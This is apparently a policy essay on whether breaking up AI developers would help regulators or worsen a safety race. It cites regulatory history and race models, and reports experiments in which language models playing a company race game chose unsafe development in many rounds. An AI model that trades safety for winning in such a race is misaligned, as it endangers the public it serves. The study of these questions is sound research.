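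Unusual corporate structures have not protected independent developers from commercial pressure either. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026) previews a study for AI Now that compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' conduct. Lévesque concludes that safeguards meant to balance profit with a public mission cannot withstand financial pressure. If that holds for all three companies, ownership by a technology giant is not the cause of the failure. The Open Markets Institute may agree, since its *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* lists OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as the powerful corporations behind AI.

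### What the government could not see inside AT&T

The most developed argument for separation as a form of oversight comes from the telephone business. Until 1984 AT&T owned most of America's local telephone networks, the main long-distance network and Western Electric, which made its equipment. Regulators limited the price of local calls to AT&T's costs plus a reasonable profit. New long-distance competitors such as MCI needed AT&T's local networks to reach customers.

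This gave AT&T a reason to charge long-distance costs to local service. Suppose its engineers cost $100 million a year and spent 30 percent of their time on long distance. If AT&T charged the whole amount to local service, regulators would see local costs that were $30 million too high and let it raise local prices. Long distance would look $30 million cheaper to run, and AT&T could use the difference to undercut MCI. To catch this, a regulator would have to find out how thousands of engineers had divided their time between the two services. AT&T could also connect MCI's calls slowly or badly and give a technical excuse each time.

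The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974 and settled in 1982. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies. These companies had no reason to pay for long-distance engineers or to favor AT&T over MCI, and a regulator could compare the contracts and prices in their dealings with each. When Judge Harold Greene approved the settlement, he cited testimony from two former heads of the federal bureau that regulated AT&T, who said their agency had never been able to enforce the law against the company effectively.

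Google has a similar advantage over a regulator. If a manager moves chips from testing Gemini to training its successor, no outside company bills Google. A separate Gemini company would have to rent its chips, and the contract would show how many it rented and when. For example, Anthropic's spending commitments to Google and Amazon became public when it listed its shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes no comparable figure for Gemini.

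Contracts reveal less than this suggests if sellers can hide their terms. An Open Markets report described in The Nation (2025) found that the three big cloud companies use opaque prices and charge customers different amounts for the same service. A regulator would need the right to read the contracts, and with that right it could perhaps also demand an integrated company's internal records.

A bigger difficulty is that telephone regulators needed to know about costs, which contracts record, while a safety regulator needs test results, reports of dangerous behavior, and a manager's reasons for overruling a warning. This information is held inside the developer and would stay there after vertical separation. The AT&T case therefore supports separation as a way to detect favoritism in the supply of computing much more strongly than as a way to find out whether a model is safe.

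### Boeing and delegated certification

A regulator can depend on the company it oversees, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with Boeing. The agency has to approve every new airliner, but it lets some of Boeing's employees carry out checks on its behalf. These employees understand the aircraft best, but Boeing pays their salaries.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know this. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two planes, which crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical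 pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

AI developers similarly run most of the tests on their own models and know far more about them than any official does. But the aviation regulator was also weak because it lacked staff and money. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told senators in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An agency without that staff would have to delegate to small manufacturers too.

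Boeing is a weak argument for breaking companies up, because it was hurrying to compete with a close rival. Airbus had announced a more fuel-efficient A320 in December 2010, and Boeing decided to update the 737 the next year, when American Airlines, a loyal customer, was about to order the Airbus. Critics of racing could cite the same accidents as evidence against racing.

Boeing had also tried a form of vertical separation. In 2005 it sold the Kansas factory that made its 737 fuselages, and the factory became Spirit AeroSystems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Spirit had delivered the fuselage with faulty rivets. Workers at Boeing's plant removed the panel so that Spirit's employees could repair the rivets, and nobody put back the four bolts that held the panel in place. Boeing bought most of Spirit back in 2025 and argued that this would improve quality and safety.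 Splitting a company may leave better records for a regulator, but it also lets each of the resulting companies assume that the other has done the work.

### Fewer companies to watch

Opponents of a breakup can accept much of this and still reply that a few large companies are easier to watch than many smaller ones. Inspectors with rare skills can get to know five developers better than fifteen. Goldstein and Salib (2026) also defend concentration on other grounds, arguing that a bit of market power in AI might be a good thing and that the industry is highly innovative despite having only a few companies.

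Banking provides good evidence that attention from supervisors matters. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses the fact that the Federal Reserve supervises banks through twelve districts and gives the most attention to the largest banks in each. A bank can therefore rank near the top in one district while an equally large bank ranks far lower in another. Time records show that supervisors spent more hours on the top-ranked banks, even after accounting for differences in size, complexity and risk.

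They then compared top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks under closer supervision held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They didn't grow more slowly or earn less. This is encouraging for AI regulation in general, since companies often warn that oversight will hold them back.

The result also counts against the strong claim that size defeats oversight, because these were the largest banks in their districts and supervision still worked. But the study compared banks of similar size, so it doesn't show whether one large bank is safer than the two smaller ones a breakup would create. Bank supervisors also have broad legal powers to examine records and demand changes, so the result applies to AI only if AI inspectors have comparable powers. Jayapal's charter would provide some of those powers.

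Lynn also objects to relying on a few big companies because a government could take them over. Before the 2024 election, he warned that Donald Trump might seize control of Google, Facebook and X and make them work for him. Lynn said that once the state and the companies had blended, nobody would know who was in charge. He based this prediction on the history of fascism. The study of banks has no bearing on it, because the researchers measured how well supervision restrains a company and assumed that the supervisors were trying to protect the public.

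## Whether a breakup adds frontier developers

The fear of racing rests partly on how many frontier developers there would be after a breakup. Estimating that number for the day a remedy takes effect is fairly easy, but predicting how long it would last is much harder.

### Three developers or five

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. In October 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. Models already released by two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, scored 32, lower than Anthropic's small model, Haiku.

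Ordinary users rank the models differently. On Arena, a website, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Google held the top three places there in the week to November 22 and Meta came fourth, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site. Anthropic's newest model came seventh, and no Chinese model made the top 20. But the gaps are small. Arena uses the rating system from chess, in which a lead of *d* points gives a model a 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) chance of winning a vote. Google's leader was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese model, so voters would prefer it to that model only about 56 percent of the time.

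A third way to compare developers is by how many days their models lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model had first scored as well as each of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's new model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Developer | Country | Evidence from late 2026 | Frontier developer? |
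|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 58 on the index | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 57 on the index | Yes |
| Google | US | 50 on the index; first on Arena | Yes |
| Meta | US | Fourth on Arena | Arguably |
| Moonshot | China | 46 on the index; 93 days behind | Arguably |
| Amazon | US | 177 days behind | Not yet |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu | China | 32 on the index | No |

Meta's claim rests on a popularity vote and on its Muse Wonder model coming first in one of the nine evaluations. Moonshot's depends heavily on the choice of test. Four days before the new index appeared, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi had scored 55 on the old index, ahead of the best Google and OpenAI models and behind only Anthropic's. Kimi may have fallen back on the new index because most of it uses private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

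Counting both gives five frontier developers, three of them beyond dispute. Four of the five are American, and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, also counts four substantive providers of closed models. The five don't include xAI or Microsoft. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* describes xAI's Grok as not yet a serious contender to ChatGPT and Claude, and puts Microsoft's own models below the frontier. All this evidence concerns public models, and a laboratory may have better unreleased ones.

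### Five remedies

If Google sold its cloud business and kept Gemini, there would still be five frontier developers, because no laboratory would have opened or closed. Google would have to rent computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The cloud's buyer would own many chips and might be tempted to start its own laboratory, but a lasting separation rule like Jayapal's would forbid that.

Amazon (the case Jayapal confirmed in December) and Microsoft aren't among the five frontier developers, so forcing either cloud company to give up its own models wouldn't change the number. But it would remove a possible sixth. Amazon (2026) tested its model Ergo on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. Ergo scored 65, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 59 but well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 85. Amazon is six months behind and has a lot of money, which makes it one of the likelier newcomers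 to the frontier. If it sold the team to another laboratory, that rival would gain the researchers, while the published version of Ergo would stay available to everyone.

If Google had to give up its models, it would in practice spin off Google DeepMind, because nobody would shut down a business that valuable. The laboratory would change owners, and the number of frontier developers would stay at five. It would rise to six only if Google built a replacement that reached the frontier.

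Google might not replace DeepMind after a breakup. Apple could afford a frontier laboratory but chose to use Google's models instead, as Brookings notes, and Google could buy Gemini from DeepMind in the same way. Microsoft bought models from OpenAI and also built its own. Google would probably do both too, since search is too important to leave to a supplier. It is much less certain that its new laboratory would match the leaders. Of the four other technology giants with their own laboratories (Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX), only Meta is now arguably at the frontier. Google would start with better chips and more experience than they did, but many of its best researchers would have left with DeepMind. It would have to pay a premium to hire them back, and each one it recruited would weaken DeepMind.

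Dividing one developer into two is the only remedy that adds a frontier developer immediately. Both halves of Google DeepMind could start with a copy of the same Gemini model, but they would have to divide the chips and the budget. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models has grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year, which means it doubles in a little over seven months. If capability depended only on spending, a half with half the budget would end up about seven months behind where the undivided laboratory would have been, a longer delay than Amazon's present one. Outside investors or more efficient methods could make up the difference. Otherwise, one or even both halves could drop out of the leading group.

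Barring cloud companies from owning shares in developers does not add any frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are large enough to look for money elsewhere, but smaller developers may find that harder. The ban could also keep some of them independent, because investors sometimes buy the companies they fund. In March 2024, Microsoft, an investor in the startup Inflection AI, hired its co-founders and most of its staff and paid $650 million for a license. Korinek and Vipra call the deal an acquisition by proxy.

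| Remedy | Frontier developers at first | Likely number later |
|---|---|---|
| Google sells its cloud and keeps Gemini | 5 | 5, or 4 if it can't keep up while renting |
| Amazon or Microsoft gives up its own models | 5 | 5, with one fewer possible newcomer |
| Google spins off DeepMind and builds no replacement | 5 | 5, or 4 if DeepMind can't pay its way |
| Google spins off DeepMind and builds a replacement | 5 | 6 if both laboratories keep up |
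| An order splits Google DeepMind in two | 6 | 4 to 6, depending on what the halves can raise |
| Cloud companies may not own shares in developers | 5 | 5, with less money for small developers |

### Entry, exit and merger

The number of frontier developers in the years after a breakup depends on how many the market can support. Korinek and Vipra think the market tends toward only a few. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and running it for one more customer costs little. One model can also serve many industries, so the developer with the most customers can spread its training costs the most widely.

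If training costs grow faster than revenue, companies can quickly be forced out of the market, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose each developer spends $20 billion a year on training, and customers pay the industry $100 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. If the developers share that money equally, the market can support five of them. The next year, training costs triple to $60 billion per developer. The market can then support three developers if the $100 billion has doubled, or six if it has quadrupled. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

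They expect two other forces to favor the leaders. Users tend to stay with the product they know, and a laboratory with a better model can use it to write code and speed up work on the next one, which could widen its lead each time. But unlike with a social network, people get little direct benefit from others using the same chatbot, so this market may not tip toward one company as easily as social media did.

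A well-funded newcomer can still reach the frontier, but staying there has been harder. xAI reached third place on a forerunner of Arena's ranking in 2024, 17 months after its founding. Its owner, SpaceX, now rents computing to a competitor, Anthropic, which pays $1.25 billion a month to use the Colossus supercomputer, according to TechTalks. By comparison, the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. The two figures aren't equivalent, because the rent also covers running models for customers, but they give a sense of the spending a newcomer now has to match. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has blamed high costs for the small number of developers, according to Brookings.

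Separating clouds from models could help newcomers because an integrated company has a reason to keep chips from its rivals, while a cloud company without models would rent to anyone who paid. But renting to everyone on equal terms doesn't increase the supply of chips, so when they are scarce, a newcomer's share has to come from another customer. A cloud company may also prefer a customer that can sign a ten-year contract.

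A developer separated from its parent would have less time to become profitable. The AI Now Institute argues that the big technology companies have enough money to absorb short-term losses while they look for profitable uses of AI. An independent DeepMind would lose that support. It would also be exposed to what economists call a hold-up problem, because it has built its models around Google's own chips and Google could raise their price. If DeepMind ran short of money and another frontier developer bought it, the breakup would have removed a competitor rather than added one. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important part in the 2024 deals that absorbed Inflection, Adept and Character.ai.

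A financial crash would make such mergers more likely. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a bust like those in the railroad industry, unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, J. P. Morgan and other bankers merged bankrupt American railroads into a few large systems. This risk is a reason to limit takeovers before a crash, but also to be careful about when to order a spin-off, because a developer that lost its parent a year before a crash would have new bills and few willing lenders.

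Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also raises the possibility of consolidation after a bust, but suggests that open-weight models could remain useful, as the tracks of bankrupt railroads did. People who have already downloaded a model can still run it if its developer closes.

If the market has room for only three or four developers, a sixth may not last, but the years before the weaker companies fail could be the most dangerous. Korinek and Vipra write that companies in the early markets for online platforms accepted heavy losses because each hoped to be the survivor that earned monopoly profits. AI developers in that position would be under great pressure to release quickly. Korinek and Vipra conclude that if AI becomes seriously dangerous, safety will have to take priority over competition.

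### Close rivals and foreign rivals

The total is also a poor measure of how close the developers are in capability, which Askell and colleagues thought mattered more. The two leaders on Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic and OpenAI, are one point apart. Both are independent, so vertical separation wouldn't divide either of them. A new laboratory six months behind them would also do little to change how tempted they are to skip a month of testing. Splitting Google DeepMind could matter much more if Arena's voters are right that it leads.

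An American law couldn't break up Moonshot, which is a Chinese company. Suppose a breakup set the American leaders back three months while Moonshot continued at its present pace. Moonshot would roughly catch up, and the leaders would have another close rival even though the number of companies hadn't changed. This assumes that Moonshot doesn't depend on American advances. If it learns a lot from American models, it would slow down too.

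Estimates of how long American developers could slow down before a foreign rival caught up vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. If private tests are the better guide, American developers could slow down for longer.

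Open-weight models also let companies enter the market without paying for all the training. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model by adapting Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, TechTalks reports. Brookings quotes Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, as saying there is an "80% chance" that a startup seeking his firm's money uses a Chinese open-source model. Such companies aren't frontier developers, but they can sell products that compete with those of frontier developers, and no rule about who owns an American cloud would stop them.

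The worry that a breakup would add frontier developers therefore applies most clearly to a horizontal breakup, which the main American proposals don't include. It applies to a DeepMind spin-off only if Google is free to build another laboratory and succeeds. Critics of orders to sell a cloud business, a weaker model business or shares in a developer need a different argument, such as that the remaining developers would be poorer, more evenly matched or less careful.

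## What models and experiments show about the number of competitors

According to the racing argument, developers would become less careful if a breakup added a frontier developer. Researchers have tried to estimate the size of this effect with mathematical models and with experiments in which people play games for money. Most models predict more danger with more developers, but the reasons and the number of developers required differ from model to model. The experiments barely test the effect of adding competitors.

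### A leader's safety depends on its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. A developer can win through skill or by skimping on precautions.

Each developer has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *m* with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower its score, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

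A developer values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. It doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability. Then only the top two developers matter. Let *d* be the leader's lead in capability over the second developer, and suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second developer has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *d*, which is also its expected payoff from winning this way. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile when

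*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader can choose a safety level up to its lead divided by the enmity. If it were any safer, the second developer would take more risks and win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety to 0.6. Once the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

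The number of developers matters because it affects the average lead. If *n* developers have random capabilities between 0 and *m*, they divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average. The gap between the top two is one of them, so the expected lead is *m*/(*n* + 1). As long as *m* is no larger than *e*, the average chance of disaster is

1 − *m*/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

Armstrong and colleagues get the same formula by adding up the risk over every possible lead. When *m* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five. Each additional developer raises the risk by less than the one before, and a sixth would bring it to 86 percent.

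These percentages apply when rivals hate each other's success and recklessness can make up for any lack of skill. They aren't forecasts. If skill matters more, so that *m* is 2, the risk is much lower but still rises with the number of developers, from 42 percent with two to 67 percent with five.

The formula also assumes that a newcomer is as likely as any other developer to be good. With six developers, the new one would be among the top two only a third of the time. If everyone knew that a sixth laboratory was well behind, as a replacement built by Google might be, the lead and the risk would stay the same. But if a court split the leading developer in half and both halves stayed in front, the lead would be zero, and in the model the winner would take no precautions.

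### When more developers don't raise the risk

The result changes when developers know less about each other. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each of the *n* developers expects to win with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety hurts a developer only if it wins, so the expected loss from cutting safety is smaller when there are more rivals. Each developer's equilibrium safety is *m*/(*en*), or 1 if *m* is at least *en*. With an *m* of 5 and an enmity *e* of 1, the risk would be zero with two to five developers and 17 percent with six.

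If developers know only their own capability, adding more of them can reduce the risk. Only those with low capability take risks in this case, and having more developers makes a low-capability winner less likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and an *m* of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two developers to 1.3 percent with five. This happens only when capability matters a lot, and additional developers increase the risk in this case too when it matters little.

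Frontier developers in 2026 are probably closest to the case in which all competitors know each other's capabilities, because anyone can test a released model. Some of this information stays private because developers also have models they haven't released.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. They think dividing a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow didn't remember each other's capabilities. Two halves of Google DeepMind would have worked together until the split, so they would know each other's capabilities better than any other rivals do.

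### A shared hazard and a commercial prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which developers choose how fast to go instead of how many precautions to take. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, looks at the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing to devote to making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. Going slower gives safety research more time to produce results before the most dangerous models arrive.

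Developers have two reasons to go faster than is best for them as a group. A catastrophe at one developer ruins all of them, so each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. They also compete for a commercial prize, which they are more likely to win if they arrive early. In Gan's main case, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Gan combines these reasons into a hurdle, which is how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a developer accepted it. Suppose there are *N* developers. Arriving a month earlier benefits a developer by *r*, because money is worth more when it comes sooner. It also improves the developer's chance of winning the prize, which adds *κπ*(*N* − 1)/*N*. Here *κ* is how strongly the contest rewards a head start, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. The developer bears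 only 1/*N* of the danger, so the danger has to be *N* times as large as these benefits before it slows down. The hurdle is therefore

*Nr* + *κπ*(*N* − 1).

With three developers, an *r* of 0.25 percent, a *κ* of 7.5 percent and a *π* of one half, the hurdle is 8.25 percent a month. If one rule set the same pace for all three, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent, because a shared delay doesn't change anyone's odds of winning and the rule would account for all of the danger. Three racing developers get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximizes their joint profits would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6 percent.

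Proposition 2 of the paper is that the hurdle rises with every additional developer. Each developer then bears a smaller fraction of the danger it causes and has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize also becomes a smaller part of what the industry stands to gain, but this doesn't fully offset the other two effects.

| Developers | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
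|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In this version of the model, adding a third developer makes a big difference to the risk, but adding a fifth doesn't change it, because four developers already spend everything on capability research except what they have to spend on safety. The effect of a breakup therefore depends on how many frontier developers there are to begin with. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count, a fourth developer would increase the risk by six percentage points. If Meta and Moonshot count too, a sixth developer wouldn't change the risk.

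Much of the table depends on numbers that Gan chose. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three developers would spend half their computing on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model can therefore show only how developers' speed would change from this starting point, not how fast they really race.

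### Where Gan's result weakens

For a breakup, Gan's most important assumption is how danger is divided among developers. In the main case, each of the *N* developers accounts for 1/*N* of the industry's danger. When a third developer joins two others, the first two developers' AI models therefore become a third less dangerous, even though the models themselves haven't changed. Gan does this to isolate the effect on incentives, but it is an odd way to model a new entrant.

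Gan also models the alternative, in which each developer has its own fixed amount of danger. Competitive pressure then peaks at three developers, and adding a fourth or fifth can lead each of them to slow down. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because a catastrophe can start in more places. This version seems more realistic. It supports the concern that more developers would increase risk, but not the usual explanation that each of them would rush more.

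Racing also adds less risk if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the risk that racing adds compared with a common rule falls from 69 to 21 percentage points. If that chance is below about 12 percent, developers would exceed the assumed speed even without a prize to compete for, so competition cannot explain that speed.

If the period would last only 9 or 12 months at full speed, and the contest is as strong as before, three developers already spend as much as they can on capability research, so a fourth couldn't make them go faster.

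The strength of the contest matters about as much as the number of developers. If a head start were half as valuable, three developers would take 29.4 months and face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly better than the result with two developers and a full-strength contest. Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 5.8 percent for four developers in a half-strength contest, compared with 8.3 percent for three in a full-strength one. A breakup that added a developer but made it much easier for customers to switch between models might therefore slow the race. But if the new developer needed an early success to survive, a head start could become more valuable.

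The number of developers would hardly matter if none of them could get ahead. Gan shows that if they all published every research finding immediately, they would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. But real developers keep findings private, and anything they published would also reach foreign rivals.

### Dividing the same resources among more companies

In Gan's model, each additional developer has its own computing power. That fits a new laboratory at Google better than a court-ordered split of an existing one, since the halves would have to share the same chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models an industry with a fixed pool of resources. Each company divides its resources between safety and speed, and more speed improves its chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that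 can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

When more companies share the same pool of chips and researchers, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. So splitting a laboratory could make the race more dangerous even without adding to that pool. This result concerns the industry's total speed, and each half could still be slower than the undivided laboratory was.

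Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies. Below it, companies expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. The reason, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, is that a company that leaves the race will still suffer from a catastrophe that somebody else causes, so it might as well stay and try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, the harm from a catastrophe falls on every player and therefore cancels out when each decides when to deploy, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter anyone.

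The critical number also determines how companies' resources affect safety. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. This complicates the case for vertical separation as a way to slow a laboratory down. Taking away Google's money and chips would delay DeepMind, but if there are few enough developers, it could also make the AGI DeepMind eventually builds less safe.

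Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. But in the same model, a new competitor can help if it is a government-backed project that puts safety first, because it could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more cautious. The effect of adding a developer therefore depends on who it is, and a laboratory that has just lost its parent company's funding is unlikely to behave like a public project.

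### People in a race for money

All these models assume that developers calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead analyzes the actual choices of 338 people recruited online and paired up as rival companies.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had used unsafe development could lose everything. Someone who chose it in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, and someone who chose it half the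 time faced half that risk.

In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each. If both always chose unsafe development, they would average 61 units each at the 10 percent maximum, 27 at 60 percent and only 7 at 90 percent. Cooperation was therefore valuable in the two riskier groups, but each player still had an incentive to cheat. Against a rival who was always safe, a single unsafe round would break the tie and raise a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99 units, even at the 90 percent maximum.

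Players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time at the lowest maximum risk and 56 percent of the time at each of the other two levels. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han incorrectly predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also incorrectly expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how they played.

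They then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round.

The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

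To explain the results, the researchers built an evolutionary model in which players tend to adopt whichever strategy earns more. Players could always play safe, always play unsafe, or start with either move and then copy the rival. Always playing unsafe did best at low risk, starting unsafe and then copying did best at medium risk, and starting safe and then copying did best at high risk.

The model matches people's behavior only loosely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's main version predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three risk levels. People's unsafe choices fell far less sharply. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better match by assuming that players often switched strategies at random and barely responded to which strategies earned more, so the match only weakly supports the theory.

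Every player in the experiment had exactly one rival, so it did not directly test the effect of adding a third or fourth. A player's setback also never hurt the other player. The experiment is more informative about how carelessness spreads. If developers copy a careless rival as these players did, one additional careless developer could make the others less careful even if it never came close to winning.

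### Language models with three to five companies

Pham and colleagues replaced the people with language models and extended the race to three, four and five companies. In the larger races they used two small OpenAI models, which made 6,120 decisions over 180 races.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
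| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models played most carelessly with four companies, and neither became steadily more careless as the number of companies grew. The choice of model affected carelessness far more than the number of companies did.

Even the small differences between rows may not come from the number of rivals. The companies share the income from each round, so adding one leaves less for the others. If every company acts safely, each earns 0.33 units a round with three companies, breaks even with four, and loses 0.2 units with five. The instructions also get longer as the number of companies grows. Pham and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a test of group size alone.

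The results give some evidence that falling behind matters. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, leaders chose unsafe development more often than companies that were behind, possibly because unsafe moves had put them in the lead. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

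It's also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. In two-player races, the share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17 to 83 percent across seven models, compared with 56 percent for people. Most of the models behaved within a narrow range, while people varied a lot. Races run with language models are therefore a poor substitute for an experiment with three to five human players, which would test more directly whether the number of competitors matters.

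### Liability, reputation and customers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company that causes a disaster faces no legal liability. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes liability in a model of two companies, each of which can release its AI immediately or test it first. A company that releases before its rival gains a larger share of the market, but an unsafe AI may cause great harm, and the company pays for only part of it.

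Competition can push two companies to release their AI too early, even when they would earn more in total by waiting. This is more likely when being first is a bigger advantage and when their technologies are more alike. If one company's AI turns out to be safe, a similar rival's probably is too, which makes an early lead over that rival more valuable. The two halves of a divided DeepMind would start with the same model, which is another reason to worry about a horizontal breakup.

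In Choi and colleagues' model, competition doesn't always make companies hurry. If private tests aren't very informative, each company may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues think well-designed liability could align companies' joint interests with the public's, but that direct regulation may still be necessary when fear of missing out drives the race. Their model always has two companies, so it can't show what effect a third would have.

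The models and experiments also omit most effects of a company's reputation. The players in the experiment were anonymous and raced only once. Real developers deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that others trust may find it easier to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can keep adjusting their speed, and they sometimes both pause when they are evenly matched.

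The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan also leave out customers who value safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage a good deal of safety investment against many kinds of accident, but that frontier developers neglect the research needed to prevent catastrophes. The models are about catastrophes, so leaving out customers may be roughly right, but their predictions shouldn't be applied to everyday failures.

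### Links between the layers

None of these models includes a company that supplies its own rivals, which is the situation vertical separation addresses. Google rents computing to Anthropic and holds a 13.4 percent stake in it, so Google gains something if Anthropic wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the stake reduces Google's enmity. If Google valued Anthropic's success only for that share, its enmity would be about 0.87 instead of 1. With a lead of 0.3 over Google, Anthropic could then choose a safety level of 0.35 instead of 0.30.

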